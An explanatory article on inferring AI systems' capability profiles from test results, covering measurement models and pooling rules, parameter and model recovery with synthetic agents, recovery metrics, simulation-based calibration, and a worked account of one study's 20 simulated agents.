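# Testing capability inference on synthetic agents before using it on deployed AI systems

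## Capabilities, performance and the missing true value

Capability inference uses the record of which test items an AI system passed and failed to estimate how capable the system is along several dimensions, such as memory, planning or navigation. A good estimate would help an organisation predict how the system will do on work that no test contained. But nobody knows the true capabilities of a real system, so researchers cannot check an estimate against them directly. They therefore try the inference first on synthetic agents, artificial test subjects whose capabilities or limits they set themselves. If a method cannot recover the capabilities they set, there is little reason to trust it on a real system.

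### What a failed item leaves open

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, introduce the problem with an agent in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The agent has to fetch a reward that has disappeared behind one of three walls. This requires object permanence (knowing that unseen objects still exist), enough memory to keep track of the right wall, and enough navigational skill to get over the ramps and around the wall. If the agent fails, the cause could be a weakness in any of these abilities, or in several at once.

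Results on other tasks narrow down the cause of a failure, an approach Burden and colleagues call triangulation. If the same agent handles complicated routes when nothing is out of sight, and also does well on demanding memory tasks, then the cause is probably weak object permanence, and the agent will probably fail a new task that depends heavily on it.

Successes are ambiguous too. An agent without object permanence can pass if its training rewarded going forward a few steps and then turning left, and the reward happens to be there. To rule out that explanation, a test designer has to include items on which the habit doesn't lead to the reward.

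Performance is the observed record of an agent's successes and failures. A capability is how demanding a task the agent can manage along one dimension, and an analyst can only infer it. The full set of test items is the battery, and the agent's estimated levels on all dimensions make up its capability profile.

### Demand and the chance of success

To determine how demanding a task an agent can manage, evaluators need a scale of demand, which measures how much of a given capability each item requires. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the high jump as an analogy. If a coach knows that an athlete's capability is two metres, the coach can predict failure at three metres. Knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts would not allow this prediction, because the bars could have been at any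 height.

In some tests the demand is a physical quantity, such as the distance to a reward or the number of objects to remember. For language tasks, someone has to judge the demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for this, with levels from 0 (the item does not require the capability) to 5 and above. One of its examples is the Sally–Anne task from psychology, in which Anne moves a marble while Sally is away and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The task might rate a 4 on understanding other minds and a 0 on quantitative reasoning.

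Real agents do not switch from certain success to certain failure at one exact height. Generative AI systems in particular can give very different results when someone repeats the same task, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), an evaluation framework from Google DeepMind, points out. So the analyst works with a probability of success, and needs a measurement model: an assumed formula that turns capabilities and demands into that probability. The simplest one applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, to the difference between capability and demand:

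P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − demand))

If an agent has capability 3 and an item has demand 1, the difference is 2 and the formula gives a chance of success of about 0.88. At demand 3 the difference is zero and the chance is exactly 0.50, and at demand 5 the chance is about 0.12. Capability is therefore the demand level at which the agent succeeds half the time, and it has the same units as demand. Burden and colleagues give the example of an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres, which does very well when the reward is much closer than that, succeeds about half the time when the reward is around 20 metres away, and fails when it is much farther away.

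Most items make several demands at once, so the formula also needs a pooling rule, which fixes how the capabilities combine. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability falls short. The logistic formula agrees, giving a 0.12 chance of success, if the only ability that counts is the one furthest below its demand. If strength in one ability can instead make up for weakness in another, and the analyst averages the two relevant differences (−2 and 3) before applying the curve, the chance is 0.62. The pooling rule, which the analyst assumes, can therefore change the prediction from failure to success.

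### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues' own kind of measurement model is the measurement layout. It is a Bayesian network, which is to say a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without loops, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. On one side stand the features of the item, which the analyst knows. On the other stand the unknown properties of the agent:

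- capabilities;
- biases, meaning preferences or limitations that can help on one item and hurt on another;
- a noise level, for whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained.

Formulas along the arrows, which they call linking functions, combine all of these into the chance of passing the item.

Their layout for the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for agents in a simulated arena, is simple enough to work through by hand. The item features are the reward's size, its distance, whether it starts in front of or behind the agent, and whether it is to the left or right. The layout subtracts the distance from the agent's navigation ability, treating a reward directly behind the agent as 1.5 times as far away. It then adds or subtracts a term for any tendency to drift left or right, and the logistic function converts the result into a chance of reaching the reward. A similar calculation with the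 reward's size gives a chance of seeing it. The layout multiplies the two chances because good navigation doesn't help an agent that cannot see. The noise level then moves the product towards a constant.

Each of these choices is a claim about how the agents behave. For example, the people who built the layout chose to treat a reward behind the agent as 1.5 times as far away, rather than twice as far. Burden and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the biggest challenge in building layouts is the need for detailed domain knowledge and robust test batteries.

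### From results back to capabilities

The formulas so far predict results from capability. An evaluator needs to infer capability from results, and can do so with Bayes' rule. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the capability before any results are in. For each possible value of the capability, the measurement model gives the probability of the agent's actual results. The evaluator multiplies that probability by the prior and rescales the products so that they total one. This gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the capability after the results.

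Suppose, in a toy case, that the capability can only be 1, 3 or 5, and the analyst gives each value a prior of one third. The agent passes an item of demand 2 and fails an item of demand 4. If its capability is 3, the logistic model gives this pair of results a probability of 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. An agent at 1 would more likely fail both items and an agent at 5 would more likely pass both, so the probability is only 0.26 for each of those values. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives a posterior of about 0.51 for capability 3 and 0.24 for each of the others. The analyst is still quite unsure, but four more pairs of results like this one would raise the posterior for capability 3 to 0.95.

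The choice of items matters as much as their number. Ten straight passes on items with demand 0 would favour capability 5 over capability 3 by only about 1.5 to 1, since an agent at either level nearly always passes such items.

The same analysis works for the hidden reward. In a simplified version, the agent either has or lacks each of the three capabilities (object permanence, navigation and memory), with even odds, and succeeds only if it has all three. Failure rules out just one of the eight possible profiles, so the probability that the agent lacks object permanence rises only from 50% to 57%. If the agent then passes an item that needs only navigation, that probability rises to 67%. If it also passes an item that needs only memory, the probability reaches 100%, because the only profile that fits all three results is the one with navigation and memory but no object permanence.

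With graded capabilities, biases and noise, the exact calculation is infeasible. Burden and colleagues instead use an algorithm that samples profiles, drawing the more probable ones more often, and they summarise the samples by a mean and a standard deviation for each capability. For an Animal-AI entrant named Juohmaru, which passed 54% of 69 items, they report a navigation ability of 2.50 with a standard deviation of 1.08, on a scale from 0 to 5.3. Even if the model is right, Juohmaru's true ability could plausibly lie anywhere across most of the middle of the scale.

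### Why an average score will not do

An average score depends on the mix of test items as well as on the agent. Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), imagine an agent that reaches the reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If it then passes 1,000 easy trials with the reward straight ahead, its overall success rate rises to 95%, though it navigates no better than before. An average can also hide differences between subjects. Two people may both score 75% on a set of psychological tests, one because of a memory deficit and the other because of a problem with executive function (the control of attention and action).

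The average also does not predict performance on individual items. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics benchmark. Someone who knew only that average would have to give the model the same odds of solving a very easy problem as a very hard one.

Splitting the score by subject area is of limited help because the test items may be harder in some areas than in others. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another. The system may look better at the second, but the items there may have been easier. The paper treats a capability as a property of the system that should stay the same when the test items change, so the analyst has to account for the demand of each item when estimating it.

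### Item response theory

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has used item response theory for this purpose for decades. It also models the chance of a correct answer, typically as a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. However, the analyst starts without knowing either the difficulties or the abilities, so they give the same items to many test-takers and estimate both from the whole table of right and wrong answers.

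That makes the numbers relative. Add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, and every prediction stays as it was, so the scale has no natural zero. A common convention is to put the zero at the average of the population. If a batch of much stronger systems then joins the table, the estimated ability of an older system drops, although the system has not changed. Burden and colleagues see a particular problem here for AI, where the population of systems keeps changing. (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also places systems relative to a group, but on purpose: it compares them with a sample of human test-takers.)

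In a measurement layout, the analyst enters the demands as known quantities, taken from the distance to the reward or from a rubric. The tasks then set the scale, so one agent's results are enough to estimate its profile. This is closer to research on animal cognition, where subjects are scarce and researchers rely on carefully varied tasks. The battery must be large and varied because one agent has to supply all the information that a population would otherwise provide, and any error in the demand levels directly affects the profile. A profile is also not always fully independent of other systems. Prunty and colleagues found that they could not determine a profile's overall level from one agent's results when their formula also contained an unknown constant for that agent. They estimated one constant for all their agents together, which makes overall levels relative to the other agents again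 but preserves the pattern of strengths and weaknesses within a profile.

### Checking the inference without a true value

Burden and colleagues could not compare their estimate of 2.50 for Juohmaru's navigation ability with a true value. They knew nothing about the design of the contest entrants, and they concede that without the true abilities it is hard to say how well their method worked. Inspecting the agent might not have helped, since nobody writes a figure for navigation ability into a trained neural network. An analyst can usefully test whether the profile predicts results on further items, but two different profiles can predict the same results on a given set of items, so good predictions do not show which profile is right.

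The solution to this problem predates its use on AI. A person's memory capacity, like a machine's, can't be observed directly. Researchers who fit models to test answers or to behaviour in psychological experiments have long simulated data from parameters they chose, to check whether the fitting procedure recovers them. They call this parameter recovery, and for capability profiles it has four steps.

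1. **Fix the profiles.** Somebody writes down a level on each dimension for each synthetic agent, say 4 for memory and 2 for planning.
2. **Generate results.** For every item in the battery, a rule turns the agent's profile and the item's demands into a pass or a fail. Under the logistic model a computer works out the chance of success and then draws at random, so that an agent with a chance of 0.88 still fails about one such item in eight.
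3. **Infer blindly.** The analyst gets the items, with their features or demands, and the record of passes and fails, but not the profiles, and computes a posterior just as for a real system.
4. **Compare.** The analyst sets the inferred levels beside the ones from step 1. Recovery is the agreement between the two, and there are several ways to measure it.

Burden and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to train a varied set of real agents to chosen capability levels for a test that draws on so many abilities at once. A simulated agent only has to produce passes and fails, and its makers can give it any capability profile.

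The test depends heavily on the rule in step 2. In their workplace study, Prunty and colleagues generated the results with the same formula that they then used for the inference. For their object-permanence experiment, Burden and colleagues split into two teams, and the team that built the agents did not tell the other how it had built them.

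## How recovery is measured

The last step of a recovery test compares the inferred capability levels with the true ones. Researchers usually report several measures of how well they match, because one isn't enough. An inference method can rank the agents perfectly while overestimating all of them, or get fairly close to the true levels by assigning every agent the middle of the scale.

### Correlation and average error

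Take a single dimension, say memory, and n synthetic agents. Let c_i be the true level of agent i and ĉ_i the inferred level, usually the mean of the posterior. The most common measure is Pearson's correlation, r:

r = Σ(c_i − c̄)(ĉ_i − m) / √[Σ(c_i − c̄)² × Σ(ĉ_i − m)²]

Here c̄ is the average of the true levels and m the average of the inferred ones. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when a plot of inferred against true levels is a rising straight line. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) measure the distance between the two sets of levels, in the same units as demand:

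MAE = (1/n) Σ|ĉ_i − c_i|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(ĉ_i − c_i)²]

The RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors raise it more than many small ones. The table gives all three measures for four agents with true levels 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Inferred levels | r | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | undefined | 1.00 | 1.12 |
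| 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If every inferred level is 2 too high, the inferred levels still correlate perfectly with the true ones, but predictions based on them will be badly wrong. Under the logistic formula, an agent at level 2 has a 12% chance of passing an item of demand 4, while the inferred level of 4 would put that chance at 50%. The correlation is also perfect when the inference shrinks all the gaps between agents to a fifth of their true size. Milder shrinkage is common, because a Bayesian estimate based on little data stays close to the average of the prior.

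Answering 2.5 for every agent gives half the MAE of the answers 3, 4, 5 and 6, even though it contains no information about any individual agent. The correlation is undefined because the answers don't vary. An MAE should therefore be compared with a baseline, the error from giving every agent the average level. If the true levels follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, that baseline is about 0.8 × s. An MAE of 0.5 is no better than the baseline when s is 0.6, but much better when s is 2. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) uses the MAE to compare ways of assessing test-takers simulated by language models at preset skill levels. This comparison shows which assessment method is more accurate, but the baseline is needed to tell whether that method improves on giving every agent the average level.

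It also helps to know how much of the error is systematic. The average of the signed errors, ĉ_i − c_i, is the bias, and the squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors around it. For example, the language model at the top of a leaderboard is there partly through luck, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction for this, based on repeatedly resampling the tasks. It uses 100 synthetic benchmarks that imitate SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and fixes every model's true score. The winner's uncorrected score was 1.41 percentage points too high on average, and the correction cut that bias to 0.21. But the RMSE fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the standard deviation of the errors around the bias rose from about 1.38 points to 1.54. The drop in bias alone would therefore overstate how much the correction improved the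 estimates.

Some researchers rescale the inferred values before measuring the error. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), a study of language models as graders, first matches the mean and standard deviation of the recovered values to those of the original ones. This is reasonable in item response theory, where the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. In the table above, however, rescaling would make both 3, 4, 5, 6 and 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 match the original values exactly. This would hide an important error on a scale of known demands, where level 4 is supposed to have a meaning of its own.

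The correlation also depends on how much the synthetic agents' true levels vary. Suppose the inference makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to the true levels. If the true levels have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation will be about 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 0.25, it will be about 0.45. A high correlation on a very mixed group of synthetic agents is therefore weak evidence that the method can rank real systems that are nearly equal.

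*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends plotting the inferred values against the true ones, because recovery can be good in one range and poor in another. Its example is a simulated learner choosing between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. One parameter controls how consistently the learner picks the machine it values more. Over 1,000 simulations, the analysis recovered this parameter best between 1 and 10. Very large values are hard to tell apart because they lead to almost identical choices. Capability levels above the hardest item in a test battery are hard to tell apart for the same reason. If no item demands more than level 4, agents at levels 8 and 10 both pass nearly everything. The paper advises simulating agents in the range estimated from real data, or over as wide a range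 as possible if there are no real data yet.

### Shape and level

A profile covers several dimensions, and an inference can get some features of it right and others wrong. The level of a profile is its average over the K dimensions. Its shape is the set of distances from that average, which are the agent's relative strengths and weaknesses:

level = (1/K) Σ c_k

shape_k = c_k − level

Suppose an agent's true profile is 4 for memory, 2 for planning and 3 for navigation. Its level is 3 and its shape is +1, −1 and 0. An inferred profile of 3, 1 and 2 has the right shape, but its level is too low by 1. An organisation could still learn from it that planning is the agent's weakest capability, but would underestimate what the agent can do. On an item that demands only memory, at level 4, the agent's true chance of success is 0.50 and the inferred profile gives 0.27.

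Level is the harder of the two to recover, because an unknown constant for each agent, called an intercept, can offset it. If all of an agent's capabilities rise by one and its intercept falls by one, every prediction stays the same under a pooling rule that averages abilities or takes the weakest one. Adding items to the battery doesn't change this. With a separate intercept for each synthetic agent, Prunty and colleagues barely recovered level (r = 0.12).

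Researchers also have to choose between comparing agents with one another and comparing the dimensions of a single agent. For example, three agents might have memory levels of 3, 4 and 5 and planning levels of 2, 3 and 4, while the inference puts their memory at 1, 2 and 3 and their planning at 4, 5 and 6. Across agents, the correlation between true and inferred levels is 1 for both memory and planning. Comparing the dimensions within each agent would show that the inference rates all three as better at planning when they are actually better at memory.

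The inference can also recover each agent's relative strengths but rank the agents in the wrong order. Suppose the strongest and weakest agents are both better at memory than at their other capabilities. If the inference swaps their profiles, it still correctly finds that each is better at memory, but it ranks the weakest agent above the strongest. Someone choosing between systems for a memory-heavy job needs good recovery across agents, while good recovery within an agent matters more for deciding which parts of a job to give to one system. A single correlation over all agents and dimensions mixes the two and can be fairly high even when one of them is poor.

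Wilson and Collins also suggest checking whether the recovered values correlate with each other. If the makers set memory and planning independently, but agents with high inferred memory tend to have low inferred planning, the analysis is trading one off against the other. A different battery or a rewritten formula sometimes fixes this. If nothing does, Wilson and Collins recommend that researchers report the trade-off, so that nobody mistakes the same pattern in real data for a discovery.

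### Contraction and coverage

All the measures so far treat the inferred level as a single number, although the analysis produces a whole posterior. Posterior contraction measures how much the test results narrowed it:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A contraction of 0 means the results left the analyst as uncertain as before, and a value near 1 means they removed almost all the uncertainty. For the toy agent, whose capability is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5, the prior variance is 2.67. After one pass at demand 2 and one fail at demand 4, the variance falls to 1.96, a contraction of 0.27. After five such pairs of results, the contraction is 0.93.

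The formula for contraction does not include the true level, so an analyst can also calculate contraction for a real system. However, a narrow posterior around the wrong level scores as well as an equally narrow one around the right level.

Some recovery results are less impressive than they look because contraction and correlation are linked. If the synthetic agents come from the prior, the same measurement model generates their results and underlies the inference, and the computation is exact, then the squared correlation over many agents equals the average contraction. An average contraction of 0.75 implies a correlation of about 0.87. Under those conditions, a high correlation mainly reflects how informative the battery is and adds no evidence that the formula fits real agents.

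To find out whether the stated uncertainty is honest, researchers look at coverage. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, and coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value:

coverage = (number of intervals containing the true level) / (number of intervals)

Coverage of the 95% intervals should be close to 0.95. Much lower coverage means that the analysis is overconfident. However, an analyst can get good coverage while ignoring the results, by reporting the prior's 95% interval for every agent. Those intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time, but their contraction will be zero.

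Coverage is also a noisy measure in small studies. With 20 independent 95% intervals, a calibrated method will miss two or more true values about a quarter of the time. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any particular true value. If the makers of synthetic agents deliberately choose extreme capability levels, the prior will pull the estimates towards the middle, and coverage may fall below 95% even when the analysis contains no mistakes.

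### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn this property of the average into a test. They object to checking an inference against one known truth, because a correct program can miss the truth after an unlucky draw of data, and a faulty program can include it because its posterior is far too wide. Their procedure covers the whole prior. For capability profiles it goes like this:

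1. Draw a profile at random from the prior.
2. Simulate an agent with that profile on every item of the battery.
3. Run the inference on the simulated results and take a number of independent draws, L, from the posterior.
4. For each capability, count how many of the L draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank, and it can be anything from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times with new profiles, and plot a histogram of the ranks for each capability.

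If everything works, the histogram is flat apart from random variation. The true value comes from the prior in step 1 and the results come from the model in step 2, so given those results, the true value is one more draw from the correct posterior. With nine draws from the analysis, the true value can fall in ten places in the ordering, and each should receive about a tenth of the cases. Talts and colleagues used 100 draws and 10,000 simulated datasets in most of their examples.

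The shape of an uneven rank histogram helps diagnose the problem. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the draws, and ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, ranks pile up in the middle. If the inferred levels are systematically too low, most of the draws lie below the true value and high ranks dominate. Ranks can also pile up at the ends simply because many samplers produce draws that resemble the ones just before them, so Talts and colleagues keep only draws that are far enough apart.

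A failure means that the simulation and the inference do not match. The algorithm may be inaccurate, or the simulation code and the inference code may contain different models. In one demonstration, Talts and colleagues drew a parameter from a prior with standard deviation 10 but analysed the data using a prior with standard deviation 1. The ranks clustered at both ends of their range, and would have done so even if the computation had been flawless.

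This check tests only the computation, not whether the measurement model describes real agents. The model generates the results of every agent in the procedure, so every agent fits the model. Suppose the model averages abilities, but real agents fail whenever their weakest ability falls short. The ranks would still be uniform, because the procedure includes no real agents. Talts and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

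Passing simulation-based calibration also doesn't show that the battery is informative, because an analysis that returned the prior every time would produce perfectly uniform ranks. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) reports a result close to this. It applies such checks to a model of choices and then uses the model on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model has a sensitivity parameter for how closely an agent's choices follow the option with the highest expected value, as judged by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. In simulations, Helzner recovered the sensitivity precisely, but the choices hardly narrowed the posterior for the beliefs and preferences. The model still passed simulation-based calibration. Adding gambles with stated odds made the preferences recoverable in principle, but with a realistic number of choices, the gambles shortened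 the credible intervals for the preferences by less than 1%.

The analyst can make the check more demanding by ranking other quantities. The procedure works for any single number calculated from a profile, such as its overall level or the difference between memory and planning. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) argues that the choice of quantity determines which faults the check can detect. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to test whether the inference works given the data actually observed, instead of on average over every dataset the prior allows. For a real AI system, that would mean checking the computation around the profile the analyst is about to report.

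### Model recovery

Model recovery tests whether the analysis can identify which of several rival measurement models produced the data, whereas the checks above assume one model and test the estimates of its parameters. For example, one model might average an agent's abilities while another uses only the weakest. Researchers simulate agents under each rule, fit both models to every set of results, and count how often each model is selected.

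The winner can't simply be the model that fits best. As Wilson and Collins note, the model with the most free parameters will almost always fit the data it was tuned on best, so researchers either penalise extra parameters or compare predictions on data they held back. They enter the counts in a confusion matrix, with one row for each model that generated data and one column for each model that won. Here is an invented one:

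| Rule that generated the results | Averaging wins | Weakest ability wins |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 90% | 10% |
| Weakest ability | 40% | 60% |

Each row gives the probability that each model wins when a particular rule produced the data. With a real system, the analyst knows which model won and has to infer the rule. *The value of confidence*, a study of human learning, reports both probabilities for this reason. If the two rules in the invented table are equally likely beforehand, a win for averaging means a 69% chance that averaging produced the data (0.9 divided by 1.3). A win for the weakest ability means an 86% chance that the weakest-ability rule did (0.6 divided by 0.7). An analyst should therefore trust a win for averaging less, even though the analysis correctly identifies averaging 90% of the time and the weakest-ability rule only 60% of the time.

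When model recovery is perfect, the diagonal entries are 100% and all others are zero. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, another study of human learning, reports this result from 200 simulations, along with correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for two parameters of its best model.

The choice of simulated agents partly determines how good the confusion matrix looks. If an agent exceeds every demand of an item by the same margin, its average and smallest margins are equal, so both pooling rules predict the same chance of success. Their predictions differ only when the margins are uneven. A matrix based on agents with extreme strengths and weaknesses could therefore look excellent but be of little use for real systems with flatter profiles. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, a study of brain responses, guards against this by simulating with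 parameter values that make the rival models' predictions especially similar, which makes the test conservative.

Even a perfect confusion matrix covers only the models included in the test. If a real system follows some other rule, one of the candidates will still fit best. Similarly, Wilson and Collins call successful parameter recovery a best-case scenario because the process behind real behaviour is probably more complex than any model a researcher could devise.

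## Recovery from agents simulated by the analyst's own model

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published capability profiles of six AI systems and matched them to the work that employees do. Before profiling any real system, they tried the method on 20 synthetic agents. They simulated these agents with the same measurement model they then used for the inference, so the experiment shows how much the method can recover when all its assumptions are true.

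The simulated agents were tested on real items, which matters because the demands in a battery limit what anyone can infer from it.

### Rating items by demand

The method of rating items comes from Zhou and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Their battery, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated on 18 dimensions. Eleven of these are general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each dimension has a rubric that describes the levels and gives three sample items for each. In Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, basic arithmetic might rate low on quantitative reasoning and an Olympiad-level proof much higher. As a rule of thumb, each step up the scale cuts the share of people who could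 solve an item to a tenth.

The battery needed about 290,000 ratings. A person takes 30 to 60 minutes to apply one rubric to 50 items, so rating by hand would have taken thousands of hours. Zhou and colleagues instead gave the language model GPT-4o one rubric and one item at a time, and asked it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per rubric, with three rating each item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and the settled human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75.

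Zhou and colleagues concede that the levels have no ground truth. The agreement shows that people and GPT-4o read the rubrics similarly, but it doesn't show that the levels are right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that reuses the method, defines demands as the requirements a fully competent solver must meet to answer correctly, but an AI system might reach the answer in another way.

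Zhou and colleagues estimated a model's abilities one dimension at a time. To measure Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural sciences, they kept only the 3,785 items on which no other demand had a higher level, then fitted a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. This method mostly avoids the question of how several abilities combine, but it leaves out three quarters of the battery. Prunty and colleagues estimated all capabilities together from all the items, so they needed a pooling rule.

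### From 18 capabilities to eight

Prunty and colleagues chose their own set of 18 capabilities, such as planning, episodic memory (remembering past events) and theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want), and wrote a rubric for each. They took items from 22 benchmarks. The selection mostly mirrors the demands common in those benchmarks, with some extra weight on rare, high demands. Two language models from different companies, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated every item on every capability. The researchers removed items without valid ratings, which left 19,535.

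Prunty and colleagues dropped attention and prospective memory (remembering to carry out a plan) because the two models' ratings disagreed so much. The rank correlations between the ratings were 0.09 and −0.03, compared with 0.38 to 0.81 for the other 16 capabilities. The researchers also report that, for every capability they kept, the two ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. That is a weak standard, because the two dropped capabilities also met it, at 79% and 82%. When most ratings fall on two or three neighbouring levels, even unrelated ratings are often close. For the capabilities they kept, the researchers averaged the two ratings of each item.

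A second problem was that difficult items tend to demand many capabilities at once, which makes those capabilities hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore merged capabilities whose demands rose and fell together across the battery, leaving eight dimensions. The demand on a merged dimension is the average of the demands on its parts. They note that two quite different capabilities can be merged simply because the same items need both.

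| Dimension | Capabilities it combines | Items that demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | Working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 100% |
| Language | Language only | 100% |
| Semantic memory | Memory for facts only | 99% |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 94% |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, recognising what things can be used for | 92% |
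| Episodic memory | Episodic memory only | 50% |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, emotion perception | 42% |
| Object permanence | Object permanence only | 36% |

The average item has about six of these eight demands, and most of the demands are modest. No item reaches level 5 on any dimension, and 97% of items have a language demand of level 1 or 2.

### The measurement model

For each dimension k that an item demands, the model subtracts the item's demand, d_k, from the agent's capability, c_k. The result is the margin:

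margin_k = c_k − d_k

A positive margin means the agent has more of the capability than the item requires. The calculation excludes dimensions with a demand of 0. Prunty and colleagues treat both capability and demand levels as logarithms, so each extra level of demand multiplies an item's difficulty by about 2.7.

The pooling rule turns the item's K margins into a single number, z. This number takes the place of capability minus demand in the logistic formula, so a z of 0 gives a 50% chance of success. The simplest pooling rule takes the average:

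z = α + (1/K) Σ margin_k

Here α is the intercept. To give weaknesses more influence than they have in an average, Prunty and colleagues use a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) log[(1/K) Σ e^(−τ × margin_k)]

The exponential turns a low margin into a large term, so the weakest ability has the most effect on the sum. The temperature, τ (tau), controls how much more the weakest ability counts. The formula becomes the plain average as τ approaches 0, and z approaches the smallest margin plus the intercept as τ grows.

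The table shows the effect on two invented items, with an intercept of 0. The agent has margins of 3 and −2 on the first item, and five margins of 3 and one of −2 on the second.

| τ | Chance of success, two demands | Chance of success, six demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited (weakest ability only) | 0.12 | 0.12 |

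Prunty and colleagues eventually chose τ = 1. For an item with two demands, this is fairly close to the weakest-ability rule. Items in their battery typically have six demands, and for these it is roughly a compromise between the two extremes, because five comfortable margins reduce the effect of a bad one.

### Simulating the 20 agents

The researchers drew each agent's eight capabilities independently from the prior, a bell curve with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The 160 values range from 1.08 to 4.60. One agent has 4.27 for language but only 1.24 for action planning and simulation. The researchers used the model to calculate each agent's chance of passing each item in the battery, then made a random draw with that probability to decide whether it passed.

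They ran the experiment at five temperatures (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2) with the same 20 profiles each time. A higher temperature makes items harder for any agent with uneven margins, so at each temperature they reset the intercept to keep the agents' mean accuracy at 0.60. Otherwise recovery could have differed between temperatures only because the agents passed more items at one than at another. For the inference, they used the simulation's temperature and its prior for the capabilities, but not the true profiles. They then sampled from the posterior and took the average of the samples as the inferred level.

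*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* first estimates abilities from real data, then simulates new results from those estimates and fits the model again. This tests recovery in the range where the real subjects seem to lie. By contrast, Prunty and colleagues' synthetic agents seem to cover a narrower range than the six real systems, whose abilities they later estimated at −0.51 to 6.34.

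### Demands that always occur together

An analyst can use data to tell two capability profiles apart only if the profiles would produce different test results, a property called identifiability. If two profiles give the same chance of success on every item, adding more items of the same kind won't help the analyst determine which one the agent has.

Suppose that every item that demands memory also demands planning, and that success depends on the average margin. Agents with memory and planning levels of (4, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4) then have the same chance of success on every item, so the analyst can learn only that the two levels add up to 6. Including some items that demand more memory and others that demand more planning does not help, because under averaging one extra level of memory adds the same amount to z whether the item's memory demand is 1 or 4. To separate the two levels, the battery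 would need items that demand one ability without the other.

Practically every item in Prunty and colleagues' battery demands language as well as information integration and control. If an analyst can learn only the sum of two independent capabilities, the test results can remove at most half of the prior variance of each. This limits contraction to 0.5 and the correlation between true and inferred levels to about 0.71. Recovery at τ = 0 was slightly below these limits, with contraction of 0.45 for language and 0.39 for information integration and control, and correlations of 0.67 and 0.61.

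The soft minimum helps tell capabilities apart because it gives more weight to the smaller margin. If one item demands language at level 3 and planning at level 1, and another item does the reverse, the first mainly tests language and the second mainly tests planning. But this works only if the demands vary separately. If memory and planning demands were equal on every item, the profiles (4, 2) and (2, 4) would be indistinguishable at any temperature.

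The table gives the correlation between true and inferred levels across the 20 agents, at three of the five temperatures.

| Dimension | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Action planning and simulation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
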